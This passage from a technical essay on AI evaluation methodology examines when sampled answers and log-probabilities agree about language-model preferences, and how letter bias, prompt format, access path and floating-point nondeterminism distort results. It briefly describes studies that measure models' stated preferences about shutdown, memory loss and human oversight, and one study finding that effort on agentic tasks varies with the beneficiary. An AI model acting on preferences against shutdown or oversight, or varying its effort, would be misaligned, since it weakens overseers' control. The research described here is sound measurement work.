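The two methods gave very different results for invented adjectives such as "asneld", but no model was tested with both. In experiments, people extend the rule to new words, placing such adjectives before the noun 26 points less often than other invented ones. In forced choices, models showed differences of between −7.5 and +12.5 points, which is close to no preference. String probabilities gave differences of +45 points for Qwen3-32B and +55 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, strongly in the wrong direction.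 The closest comparison is between the base Llama and its instruction-tuned version, which showed a difference of −7.5 points in forced choices, but the two also differ in training.

The table sets out what each comparison found for levels, rankings and contrasts.

| Comparison | Levels | Rankings | Contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues: 100 samples and first-token probabilities | Close on most questions | Not tested | Not tested for countries |
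| *MORABLES*: drawn letter and most probable letter | Accuracy within 1.5 points | GPT-4o ahead of Llama on both | Lead of 13.0 points by drawn letter, 10.5 by most probable letter |
| Bonial and colleagues: GPT-4o-mini's picks and letter probabilities | Within 1 point | Not tested | Same gaps between word types |
| Nutter and colleagues: judged samples and length-adjusted probabilities | Up to 27 points apart | Similar across classes, helped by a wide range | Same direction wherever the effect is clear, but different sizes |
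| Rastogi: greedy free-text choice and letter probability | Not tested | Not tested | Same sign in 6 of 6 content comparisons and 2 of 6 location comparisons |
| Pasternak: string probability and forced choice, both from token probabilities | Accuracy often far apart | Not tested | The better method depends on the model |

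## What agreement establishes, and what it cannot

If sampling and log-probabilities both give 0.75 for candour, it is tempting to conclude that the model prefers candour. The argument for that conclusion has two premises:

1. Two methods of measuring the model's choice give the same result.
2. The errors of the two methods are independent, so the methods are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

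If sampling and log-probabilities agree, and their errors have different causes, the result probably reflects a real preference. The same reasoning works well when a mercury thermometer and an infrared one both show that a patient has a fever, because the two instruments go wrong for different reasons. Statistical tests can establish that sampling and log-probabilities agree, but their errors usually don't have different causes.

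### Errors that both routes share

Suppose an evaluator measures many items by both routes, and the readings for one item are

$$L = T + S + u_L \qquad\qquad C = T + S + u_C$$

Here $L$ is the log-probability reading and $C$ is the sampled rate. $T$ is the part that comes from the model's preference, $S$ is everything else that affects both routes equally, such as a bias towards the letter A, and $u_L$ and $u_C$ are errors that only one route makes. If these parts are uncorrelated and the two routes' own errors have the same variance, the correlation between the routes is

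$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_S^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

The correlation depends on the variances of $T$ and $S$ only through their sum. If the routes' own errors make up 2% of the total variance, the correlation is 0.98, whether preferences account for all of the remaining 98% or none of it.

The shared part can be large because both routes use the same weights and usually the same prompt. When the answer is a single letter, they also use the same next-token distribution, which one route reads and the other samples from. For example, a model might be indifferent between candour and tact but have a general bias that adds 1.10 to the logit of A. If the candid option is A in the item about the short story, the log-probability reading for candour is 0.75, and a thousand samples will contain about 750 As. The two routes agree even though the model has no preference. If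 the evaluator lists the tactful option first, both routes will give candour a rate of about 0.25.

A match between the two methods is evidence of a real preference only to the extent that it is more likely when the preference is real than when it isn't. When the answers are single letters, working code will produce a match in both cases. An evaluator who thought there was a 50% chance that the preference was real before running the second method should therefore still think so after seeing the match.

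A match between first-token log-probabilities and complete replies is more informative, because answers given later in a reply could have split differently from those given at the first token. It is good evidence against faults that affect only one route, such as a parser that records rejected options as choices, a reading taken at the wrong token position, or a low answer mass at the first token when later answers follow a different pattern.

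But a match is no evidence against faults that act on the distribution itself, such as label bias or the effect of a prompt's wording. The question may also fail to measure what it is meant to. In the item about the short story, the candid option includes explaining why the story is dull, and a model trained to explain things might choose it for that reason alone. Both routes would then agree on a number that has little to do with candour. Some coding errors also go undetected. Using one saved token sequence for both routes removes accidental differences between them, but if the chat template is wrong, it is wrong in both.

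Economists who survey people about goods without a market price have long had to judge answers they can't check. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) applied these economists' methods to six language models. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy, at ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 a year. Alexander and Kling estimated the policy's value to the household in two ways: from the lowest tax at which fewer than half of the votes were yes, and from a curve fitted to all the votes. The two estimates mostly led to the same verdicts, but Alexander and Kling call this a weak test of agreement because both estimates use the same raw data. Comparing sampled letters with their log-probabilities is a weak test for the same reason, since both summarize one distribution.

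Changing the question was a harder test. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round votes, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for a household with an income of $75,000. When Alexander and Kling instead asked for the highest tax worth paying, the model's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, even though they had raised the household's income to $100,000. A log-probability reading of the votes would presumably have confirmed a yes rate close to 1.00 without revealing this inconsistency. The prompt always listed No before Yes, so a bias towards one of the options may explain why the tax made no difference to the votes.

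### Measuring several traits in several ways

Psychologists call agreement between different measures of the same trait convergent validity. They also look for discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits don't agree too closely. If models' scores on a test of candour are nearly the same as their scores on a test of caution, some third factor probably affects both. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both kinds together by measuring several traits with several methods and setting out all the correlations in a table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

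This small correlation matrix uses invented numbers. Researchers score a large group of models on candour and caution, which are unrelated in this group. They score each trait in three ways, using letter log-probabilities, sampled letters, and open conversations rated by a judge. The candid or cautious option is always A. In the log-probability scores, 20% of the variance comes from the trait and 80% from a general bias towards or away from A. Sampling adds a little noise to these scores. In the conversation scores, half of the variance comes from the trait, a quarter from how leniently the judge treats each model, and a quarter from noise. Bold type marks the correlations between two measures of the same trait.

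| | Log-prob., candour | Log-prob., caution | Sampled, candour | Sampled, caution | Conversation, candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-prob., caution | 0.80 | | | | |
| Sampled, candour | **0.98** | 0.78 | | | |
| Sampled, caution | 0.78 | **0.98** | 0.76 | | |
| Conversation, candour | **0.32** | 0.00 | **0.31** | 0.00 | |
| Conversation, caution | 0.00 | **0.32** | 0.00 | **0.31** | 0.25 |

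Campbell and Fiske's criteria require correlations between measurements of the same trait by different methods to be clearly above zero. These correlations should also be higher than those between different traits, whether the methods are different or the same.

The matrix meets every requirement when log-probabilities and sampled letters are the only methods, since 0.98 is higher than 0.78 and 0.80, even though four fifths of the variance in the log-probability scores is letter bias. The problem becomes visible when conversations are included as a method, because candour by letters has a correlation of only 0.32 with candour in conversation but 0.80 with caution by letters. The matrix can therefore separate a trait from a method only if the methods are really different.

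Shared methods also strongly influence the results of real language model tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, it estimated how much the correlation between two benchmarks depends on a shared concept and on a shared scoring format. The coefficient for format was 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for concept. When the paper classified format only by whether an AI judge scored the benchmark, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

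Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ, a test of social bias, seems to measure the wrong thing. Models' accuracy on it followed their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

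Methods that differ a lot may not agree. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares psychological profiles from two text-analysis methods, and the correlations between their measures of the same trait average only 0.06. Correlations between different traits are about as low, so the methods don't seem to share a large error, but there is also little agreement for a shared error to explain.

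Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, applied the matrix to personas, the characters that a model plays on instruction. Four models played 75 well-known real and fictional people, and another 200 personas based on anonymous users' chats. The researchers measured six traits, including respectfulness and creative imagination, in three ways:

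- The persona rated 18 statements about itself, five times in shuffled order.
- It chose among fixed actions in 30 everyday situations, where each action had a preset score.
- It answered 18 open questions, and another model scored the answers.

For the well-known people, the average correlation between two measures of the same trait was 0.73. Of 360 such correlations, 99% were significantly above zero. They were higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods 79% of the time, and higher than those between different traits measured by the same method 71% of the time. All the requirements were met in 68% of cases, and in 75% and 63% of cases for the two sets of chat-based personas. Respectfulness and emotional volatility always met the requirements, but creative imagination often did not.

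These results mean more than a match between sampling and log-probabilities would, because a rating scale, a fixed choice and an open answer can go wrong in quite different ways. The correlations also compare personas played by the same model, so a bias that raises every persona's score equally has no effect on them. But one model produces all three measurements, and it could apply the same stereotype of a persona each time. Zhang, Tan and colleagues accept that the matrix can't rule this out. For the well-known people, they also compared the results with public votes on each person's personality. The fixed choices correlated at 0.80 with the persona's own ratings but only 0.57 with the votes. For the open answers, the correlations were 0.71 with the ratings and 0.52 with the votes. Noise in the votes may explain part of the gap, and errors shared by the three measurements may explain the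 rest.

An AI judge can be another source of shared error. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) compared models' self-reports with ratings of their behaviour, and had people rate a sample of 300 replies. According to Zhang, Tan and colleagues, Contreras found that self-reports can share variance with AI judges' ratings that human ratings don't share.

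### When response bias looks like personality

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) measured how large a shared error can be. It gave 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 open and 10 commercial, two sets of tests designed for people. The first was a 300-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the second was 24 scales and tasks about taking risks. With each of the five trait scales counted separately, there were 29 instruments. For comparison, the study used answers from 20,993 people to the personality questionnaire and from 1,507 people to the risk tests.

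Their analysis depends on items that ask about the same trait in opposite directions. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item, because agreeing indicates more of the trait. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, because agreeing indicates less. They model the answer of model $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the middle of the scale, $\theta_i$ the model's trait, $b_i$ its response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ noise. The keying $k_j$ is 1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items. A strong trait therefore pushes the answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while a bias towards high numbers raises both. If $F$ and $R$ are a model's average answers to the forward and reverse items, its trait and bias are estimated by

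$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F - R}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat b = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.6 on the reverse items of a neuroticism scale from 1 to 5. The estimated trait is 3.3, close to the middle, and the estimated bias is 0.9. The forward items alone would give a score of 4.2, which looks very neurotic, while the reverse items alone would give 2.4 after flipping, which looks fairly calm.

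Across many models, the covariance of $F$ and $R$ equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $F$ and $R$, the share of the variation between models that comes from bias is

$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

For neuroticism, $\rho$ was +0.68 for the language models and −0.82 for people, so bias accounts for 84% of the variation between models and 9% of the variation between people. Across all five traits, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% between people. Without the five models that gave the same number to every item, the models' correlations still range from +0.55 to +0.74, or shares of about 78% to 87%.

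Larger open models were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not significant for any trait. The commercial models did better and matched the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but their bias was roughly double the human level on openness and extraversion. Some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones, so a general tendency to agree with the user can't explain the bias.

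The bias also makes a test look reliable. Psychologists often judge a scale by how strongly its items correlate after flipping the scores on reverse items. Across the 29 instruments, this consistency fell as the proportion of reverse items rose, almost linearly for models (a correlation of −0.95) and less closely for people (−0.41). For models, the average inter-item correlation was 0.61 on instruments with few or no reverse items, high enough to suggest a coherent trait, but about zero on balanced instruments. Behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, showed the same pattern, so replacing questionnaires with choices didn't solve the problem.

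Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten conditions, some using generated text and others using logits, and the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. The two methods were closely related, because the text conditions used greedy decoding limited to the permitted answers. When each answer is one token, this always returns the most probable permitted answer in the same distribution that the logit conditions take their scores from. The result therefore shows that the bias doesn't come from reading logits instead of text, but not whether it would persist in free replies. Meyer and colleagues think it implausible that random sampling would change the result much. That seems right for single-token answers, but a reply that discusses the item first could end with a different answer.

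The 81% to 90% figure is the share of the differences between models that is due to bias, not the share of any single answer. If developers train their models towards similar characters, the variation in traits shrinks and the share of bias rises, even if each model's character is stable. However, the models' estimated traits lay close to the middle of the scale, which isn't what a strong shared character would look like. The questions may also be unsuitable for language models, since many presuppose a body or a social life ("I like to go to parties"). For these reasons, Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that language models have no dispositions.

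The same arithmetic works for a forced-choice item. Suppose the model chooses candour at a rate of 0.75 when it is option A and 0.55 when it is option B. The logit leads are 1.10 and 0.20. Half of their sum, 0.65, estimates the preference for candour, which corresponds to a rate of 0.66. Half of their difference, 0.45, estimates the bias towards option A. In the extreme case, called position lock, the bias determines every answer. Sampling and log-probabilities would still agree in each order, so their agreement cannot reveal the bias.

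### Checking choices against behaviour

An evaluator can avoid some shared errors by testing whether a measured preference predicts what the model does in a different task. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, three times each. A judge classified the models' behaviour on 23 points, including whether they asked the user questions and what they did when requirements conflicted. The researchers then asked 14 of the models multiple-choice questions about how they typically behave, repeating each question ten times with the options shuffled.

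The answer a model gave most often matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the points, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Results ranged from 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Unstable behaviour can't easily explain the mismatch, because the researchers could match a model's profile from half of the tasks to its profile from the other half about 90% of the time. A bias towards one letter is also an unlikely explanation, because the answer options were shuffled. The answers came from repeated samples, and a perfect match with log-probabilities would not have made them describe the models' behaviour any more accurately.

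*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found a closer link. The researchers asked five models which they preferred in every pair of 72 entities that could receive donations. In separate queries, they then asked for direct rankings and for advice to users, and gave the models tasks where success would earn money for one of the entities. The table shows how closely each result followed the pairwise preferences.

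| Compared with the pairwise preferences | Rank correlation for the five models |
|---|---|
| Direct ranking of 36 entities | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advice on which of two entities should get a donation | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advice on how to divide $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusals to advise, more frequent for less-preferred entities | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on reading questions | −0.24 to 0.64 |

As a discriminant check, the study also had the models put the entities in alphabetical order. They did this almost perfectly, and the order was unrelated to their preferences, so the preference rankings were not just a product of the request to rank things.

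The correlations mostly fall as the tasks become less alike. Pairwise advice closely resembles the original question, since both ask the model to choose between the same two entities. It tracks the pairwise preferences more closely than the direct ranking does, although the direct ranking is meant to measure those same preferences. The shared format is probably part of the reason, but the comparison is rough because the direct ranking covered only half of the entities. The refusals are better evidence that the preferences matter, because no one asked the models to express a preference by refusing.

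On the reading questions, Slama and colleagues found that two models did better, by under 1 percentage point, when a preferred entity would benefit, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear effect. They found no effect on longer agentic tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that how long models persist in an agentic task depends on who would receive the donation. The link between preference and effort may therefore vary with the task or the models.

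Economic preferences also transfer imperfectly from questions to games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard preference questions with their choices in strategic games. The preferences estimated from the questions gave more weight to the partner's payoff and the environment than the models' choices in the games did.

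A model's measured behaviour depends on how researchers elicit it, so behaviour isn't a neutral standard either. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in abstract questions and in concrete dilemmas. When both formats forced a choice, the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. When the abstract questions also allowed "equal" or "depends", and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because so few clear choices remained.

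Mahajan and colleagues say the rise to 0.7 comes from removing weak preferences. That is plausible, but it also means a researcher could find a strong link or none for the same model by changing the permitted answers. A behavioural test is therefore more convincing if the researchers fix its format before they see the results.

### Which readout to believe

If the two methods disagree and no bug explains it, researchers have to decide which result to report. Many favour the sampled text because that is what users see. Wang and colleagues favoured it after finding that written replies were steadier than first-token answers, and Meyer and colleagues argue that a deployed model's default behaviour matters most for its use. The argument is very strong when a study makes a claim about behaviour. If a model refuses a moral question every time, no user will receive one of the lettered answers, even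 if its letter has a probability of 0.9.

But users seldom ask a chatbot to reply with only A or B, as forced-choice studies do. The text that models wrote in *AGENTHABIT* also gave a wrong picture of their own habits about half the time. The argument from what users see therefore supports sampling ordinary conversations much more than it supports sampling letters.

Other researchers prefer scored probabilities because they can carry more information. A greedy reply doesn't show how close the options were, and a written rationale can lose information that the first token still reflects. In Kraisingkorn and colleagues' study of shoppers, scores taken before a rationale usually ranked customers better than scores taken after one. The researchers could confirm that the additional information was real because they knew what the customers had done.

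A dilemma has no record of outside facts to check against. Even where such a record exists, predicting those facts well is different from measuring the model's choice. For single-letter answers at a temperature of 1, the only advantage of log-probabilities over sampling is precision. For longer answers, scored probabilities are well supported as a way to predict an outside fact but poorly supported as a way to describe what the model will say.

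Pasternak suggests that neither readout has to be the true one. The debate in linguistics is partly about whether a model judges sentences with the same knowledge it uses to write them. Song, Hu and Mahowald looked for evidence of this in 2025 and found none. Pasternak's interpretation is that a language model has to process input as well as produce output, and the two tasks may use different knowledge. Asking for a judgement would then test something like comprehension, and string probabilities would test something like production. The result could also mean that the judgements are only recited facts, and that string probabilities alone show what a model knows about language. If Pasternak's interpretation extends to choices, picking the candid option from a list and writing a candid reply unprompted would be two separate behaviours, each with its own rate.

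Some evidence supports this view, since strange ways of marking emphasis harmed string probabilities more than forced choices in Pasternak's tests. But it can also be a convenient excuse, because anyone with two conflicting results can claim that they measure different things. The view doesn't apply to single letters drawn at a temperature of 1, where both routes measure the same distribution. Elsewhere, researchers who rely on it have to make a prediction that could fail. To explain the opposite signs in Rastogi's study this way, for example, a researcher would have to state in advance which other behaviours should follow the letter probabilities and which should follow the free-text choices, and then test both.

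## Results that change with the prompt, the access path or the serving system

The apparatus is everything besides the model's weights that can affect a measurement, including the order of the options, the wording of the question, the program that sends it and the hardware that runs the model. A difference in apparatus can by itself make sampling and log-probabilities disagree, so researchers have to rule one out before they explain conflicting results as two separate behaviours. Even when both methods use the same apparatus and agree closely, another prompt or program could change the number they agree on.

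### The same letter in both orders

Evaluators often deal with a bias towards one letter by asking each question in both orders and pooling the answers. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that pooling can make an extreme bias look like a balanced preference. Suppose a model always answers A to the item about the short story. Its choice rate for candour is 1 when candour is option A and 0 when candour is option B. With equal numbers of draws from the two orders, the pooled rate is

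$$\frac{1 + 0}{2} = 0.50$$

An indifferent model, which picks each option half the time in either order, has the same pooled rate.

Log-probabilities would reproduce this false neutrality. If the letter A has a probability of 0.99 in both orders, candour gets 0.99 in one order and 0.01 in the other, which averages to 0.50.

Both sampling and log-probabilities show the position lock when the two orders are examined separately, but log-probabilities can also show a weak leaning underneath it. Suppose A has a probability of 0.995 when it stands for candour and 0.98 when it stands for tact. The log-odds of candour are then 5.29 and −3.89. Their average is 0.70, which corresponds to choosing candour at a rate of 0.67. An evaluator who samples 20 answers in each order has about a 60% chance of getting A all 40 times, which would show no leaning. It's debatable whether a leaning that so rarely changes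 the answer counts as a preference.

Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, such as loyalty against fairness, and drew 40 answers per dilemma, 20 in each order. They summarised each model with a concentration index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} 2\,|P_i - 0.5|$$

Here $P_i$ is the pooled rate for one side of dilemma $i$, and $I$ is the number of dilemmas. The index is 1 if the model always takes the same side of each dilemma, and 0 if every pooled rate is 0.5. Six models scored between 0.77 and 0.95. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.48, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06, so an auditor might conclude that these three hold weak or neutral values.

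Won and colleagues checked for position lock by counting the dilemmas on which a model's majority letter was the same in both orders of the options. DeepSeek chose the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas, Opus on 11 and Sonnet on 9. On one dilemma, Opus answered B in all 20 draws in each order, so its pooled rate was exactly 0.50.

Some of these matches could be luck. An indifferent model with 20 draws per order has a majority of As with probability 0.412, a majority of Bs with probability 0.412, and a tie otherwise. The chance of the same majority in both orders is therefore

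$$2 \times 0.412^2 = 0.339$$

or about 6 dilemmas out of 18. DeepSeek is far above this floor, and an indifferent model would reach Opus's 11 less than 2% of the time. Won and colleagues treat Sonnet's 9 as undetermined, because an indifferent model would get at least that many about 12% of the time.

The evidence against Sonnet may be stronger than that. If Sonnet had answered some dilemmas at random, about two thirds of those dilemmas should have had no match, each with an index of roughly 0.1. But Sonnet's index on the nine unmatched dilemmas was 0.87, so it could have answered hardly any of them at random. The nine matches therefore seem more likely to come from a lock than from chance.

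Across the nine models, the share of locked dilemmas and the concentration index have a correlation of −0.986, which follows largely from the definitions. A locked dilemma has a pooled rate near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to the index, while any other dilemma adds at most 1. The index therefore can't be much higher than 1 minus the locked share. If all models were equally decided on their unlocked dilemmas, the correlation would be almost exactly −1 whatever they preferred. Won and colleagues note this and put more weight on how decided each model is where it does respond to content. On its seven unlocked dilemmas, Opus had an index of 0.62, so its overall 0.34 reflects both moderate preferences and a tendency to repeat a letter.

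### One model through several programs

Won and colleagues first accessed the Claude models through a subscription command-line program, and DeepSeek through a general-purpose program for running agents. They then measured the three low-scoring models again through the providers' raw APIs, and once more with reasoning enabled.

| Model and measure | Original program | Raw API | Reasoning enabled |
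|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, concentration index | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Opus, share locked | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet, concentration index | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Sonnet, share locked | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek, concentration index | 0.06 | | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek, share locked | 1.00 | | 0.22 |

DeepSeek has no middle reading because it returned empty replies without a reasoning budget. Opus's locked share through the raw API is 0.39, already close to the 0.339 that indifference alone could produce.

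More reasoning can't explain the largest change in Opus's index, although the paper describes these conditions as permitting more and more of it. Reasoning was off in both the command-line program and the raw API, yet the index rose from 0.34 to 0.66 between the two. Even with reasoning enabled at maximum effort, Opus reasoned before only 127 of its 720 answers. In a later comparison with the same settings, it reasoned in 150 of 717 draws when the dilemmas were in Korean and 562 of 720 in English. An evaluator who records only "reasoning on" therefore doesn't know how often the model reasoned.

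The command-line program adds its own system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's question. To test whether such instructions matter, Won and colleagues added a typical agent-style system prompt to the raw API. Opus's rates moved by an average of 0.170 per dilemma and Sonnet's by 0.126. Sampling noise explains part of this, since two identical runs with 40 draws each can differ by up to about 0.09 on average. The prompt also reduced Opus's refusals from 85 in 720 draws to none. But it didn't reproduce the command-line program's answers, and that program's system prompt is proprietary, so it remains uncertain why the program's answers differ from the raw API's.

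The size of the effect depends on the program. GPT-5.5's rates differed by only 0.008 between one subscription client and the raw API, but a third program moved them by about 0.25. Changing the language of the dilemmas from Korean to English moved eight models by 0.15 to 0.26 on average. Some comparisons between models still held. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher index than Opus under all three access conditions, and Grok-3 and GPT-5.5 took clearly opposite sides on ten of the 18 dilemmas.

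Using different access paths can easily distort a comparison of sampling with log-probabilities. A consumer or subscription program may not return log-probabilities, so an evaluator might sample through that program and read probabilities through the API. The visible question would be the same, but the hidden system prompt would differ, and so would the choice rate. The stepwise comparison avoids this by using one saved token sequence for both measurements, which is impossible if the program hides part of the prompt.

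### How much depends on the question format

Hiding the prompt isn't necessary for the format to matter. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown, loss of memory between conversations and human oversight, in five formats:

- The model chose between two described outcomes.
- The model predicted which of two outcomes it would choose.
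- The model collected points at a cost that rose in numbered steps, and the score was the step at which it stopped.
- The model faced the same kind of trade-off with the cost described in words.
- The model stated the rate at which it would exchange one outcome for another.

Hung repeated every combination five times and converted the results to a common scale. Three models returned too few usable scores for a balanced analysis. Hermes often hit the limit on reply length, Claude answered 0 to every scored exchange-rate question, and Llama also had missing scores. The main results therefore cover GPT, Gemini, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek.

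The analysis divides the variance of the scores by source.

| Source of variance | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Outcomes that all models and formats rank high or low | 17.9% |
| Formats that change the ranking for all models alike | 29.7% |
| Models that differ in the same way under every format | 2.7% |
| Models that differ in ways that depend on the format | 18.6% |
| Variation between repeats | 31.1% |

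If GLM rates shutdown lower than Kimi does in every format, the difference counts towards the 2.7%. If GLM rates it lower in paired choices but higher in exchange rates, the difference counts towards the 18.6%. Hung's headline figure compares these two components, using their unrounded variances:

$$\frac{0.1963}{0.1963 + 0.0279} = 0.876$$

So 87.6% of the variance that distinguishes one model's ranking from another's depends on the format. To measure how far noise alone could raise this ratio above zero, Hung simulated 200 studies in which each model's preferences stayed the same across all five formats. The ratio averaged 0.278 and was below 0.365 in 95% of the simulations. Removing any one format or any one model from the real data left the ratio between 0.784 and 0.934.

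Hung also calculated a generalisability coefficient, which estimates how much of the variance in a model's ranking would carry over to a new set of formats and repeats:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{mo}}{\sigma^2_{mo} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mfo}}{n_f} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_f n_r}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{mo}$ is the variance from stable differences between models (0.0279), $\sigma^2_{mfo}$ is the variance from differences between models that depend on the format (0.1963), and $\sigma^2_e$ is the variance between repeats (0.3279). The study used $n_f = 5$ formats and $n_r = 5$ repeats, which gives $G = 0.348$. With one format and one repeat, $G$ is 0.051.

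With one format and unlimited repeats, the formula's last term disappears and $G$ rises only to 0.124. Exact log-probabilities would remove sampling noise in much the same way, so they couldn't raise $G$ above that limit either. Reaching 0.80 with five repeats would take about 38 formats.

Scores from similar formats agreed closely, even when scores from different formats did not. Averaged over the eight models, scores from paired choices had a correlation of 0.99 with scores from predictions of those choices, and the numbered and verbal versions of the points game had a correlation of 0.86. But paired choices had a correlation of only 0.01 with the numbered game and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung notes that an error in the direction of the verbal scale could have caused the negative value, though not the value near zero.

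The 87.6% is a share of the differences between models, not of any one model's preferences. The five remaining models had similar rankings, with correlations from 0.62 to 0.95. When models largely agree, there are few stable differences to find, so the format's share rises. The coefficient for comparing models also varied widely by outcome: it was 0.894 for human oversight and zero for deleting a model's weights. Each format had its own wording and scoring method, so the study can't show which of these caused the differences.

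A smaller change, adding neutral answers, can also affect the results. As Mahajan and colleagues allowed more neutral answers, the correlations between models' abstract values and their choices in concrete dilemmas rose and then collapsed. In the abstract questions, between 48.2% and 100% of a model's replies were "equal" or "depends". In the dilemmas, some Mistral models chose a neutral answer nearly every time. Forced choice had therefore recorded a side in many cases where the model would have taken neither if allowed.

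Suppose the item about the short story gains two options, and the model gives candour a probability of 0.15, tact 0.05, "equal" 0.20 and "depends" 0.60. Candour still has 0.75 of the probability on the two original options, but the model picks one of those options only a fifth of the time. Sampling and log-probabilities would agree both before and after the change, and neither would show which set of options better describes the model.

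A bias towards certain option letters may also affect the neutral answers. Mahajan and colleagues swapped the positions of the two values in their prompts but always kept "equal" as option C and "depends" as option D, so a model biased towards D would look uncertain. They also used greedy decoding and argued that the resulting rankings reflect genuine propensities because they were stable across identical runs. This stability rules out sampling noise but not letter bias, which would also persist across runs.

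The reply format also affects the results. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of twelve, either in free-form replies or in structured replies that had to name an option. Each task's rating had the same sign in both formats, but its size sometimes differed substantially. In free-form replies, both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked, whereas the structured format made them pick one.

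### Arithmetic that depends on other people's requests

Even with an identical prompt and settings, the probabilities can change from one request to the next, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can affect the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models use. Just above 1, the numbers BF16 can represent are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, their sum of 0.0043 is more than half a step, so adding it to 1 gives 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, the result is 1, because each is less than half a step and gets rounded away.

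A server normally processes several users' requests together in a batch, and other people's requests can slightly change the log-probabilities for yours. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this happens because the order in which fast software adds numbers depends on the shape of the whole computation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by running test prompts 50 times alongside other questions, on four types of processor. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, and more so in larger batches, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed.

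The softmax explains this pattern. When two tokens share all the probability, a small change $\Delta g$ in the gap between their logits changes the probability by about

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta g$$

A change of 0.1 in the gap moves a probability of 0.75 by about 0.02, but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.001. This noise therefore affects close dilemmas most, and these are often the most interesting ones in a study of preferences. Unlike a single log-probability reading, sampling over many requests averages out the noise.

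Under greedy decoding, a small change in token probabilities can produce a different answer. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same prompt, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so "have" was chosen instead. The text after that point can then be completely different. Across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, a small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format.

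*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, 2026) found that the same model, prompt and hardware can give different greedy outputs in BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit number formats. Whether the output changed depended mainly on how close the top two logits were.

Outsiders can sometimes work out which number format a provider uses. Turning logits into log-probabilities shifts them all by the same amount, so Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, search for a shift that turns the published values back into numbers a given format can represent. With 20 log-probabilities from one request, they could tell FP32, BF16, FP16 and an 8-bit format apart. They found that OpenAI had used FP32 logits for GPT-4 but BF16 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

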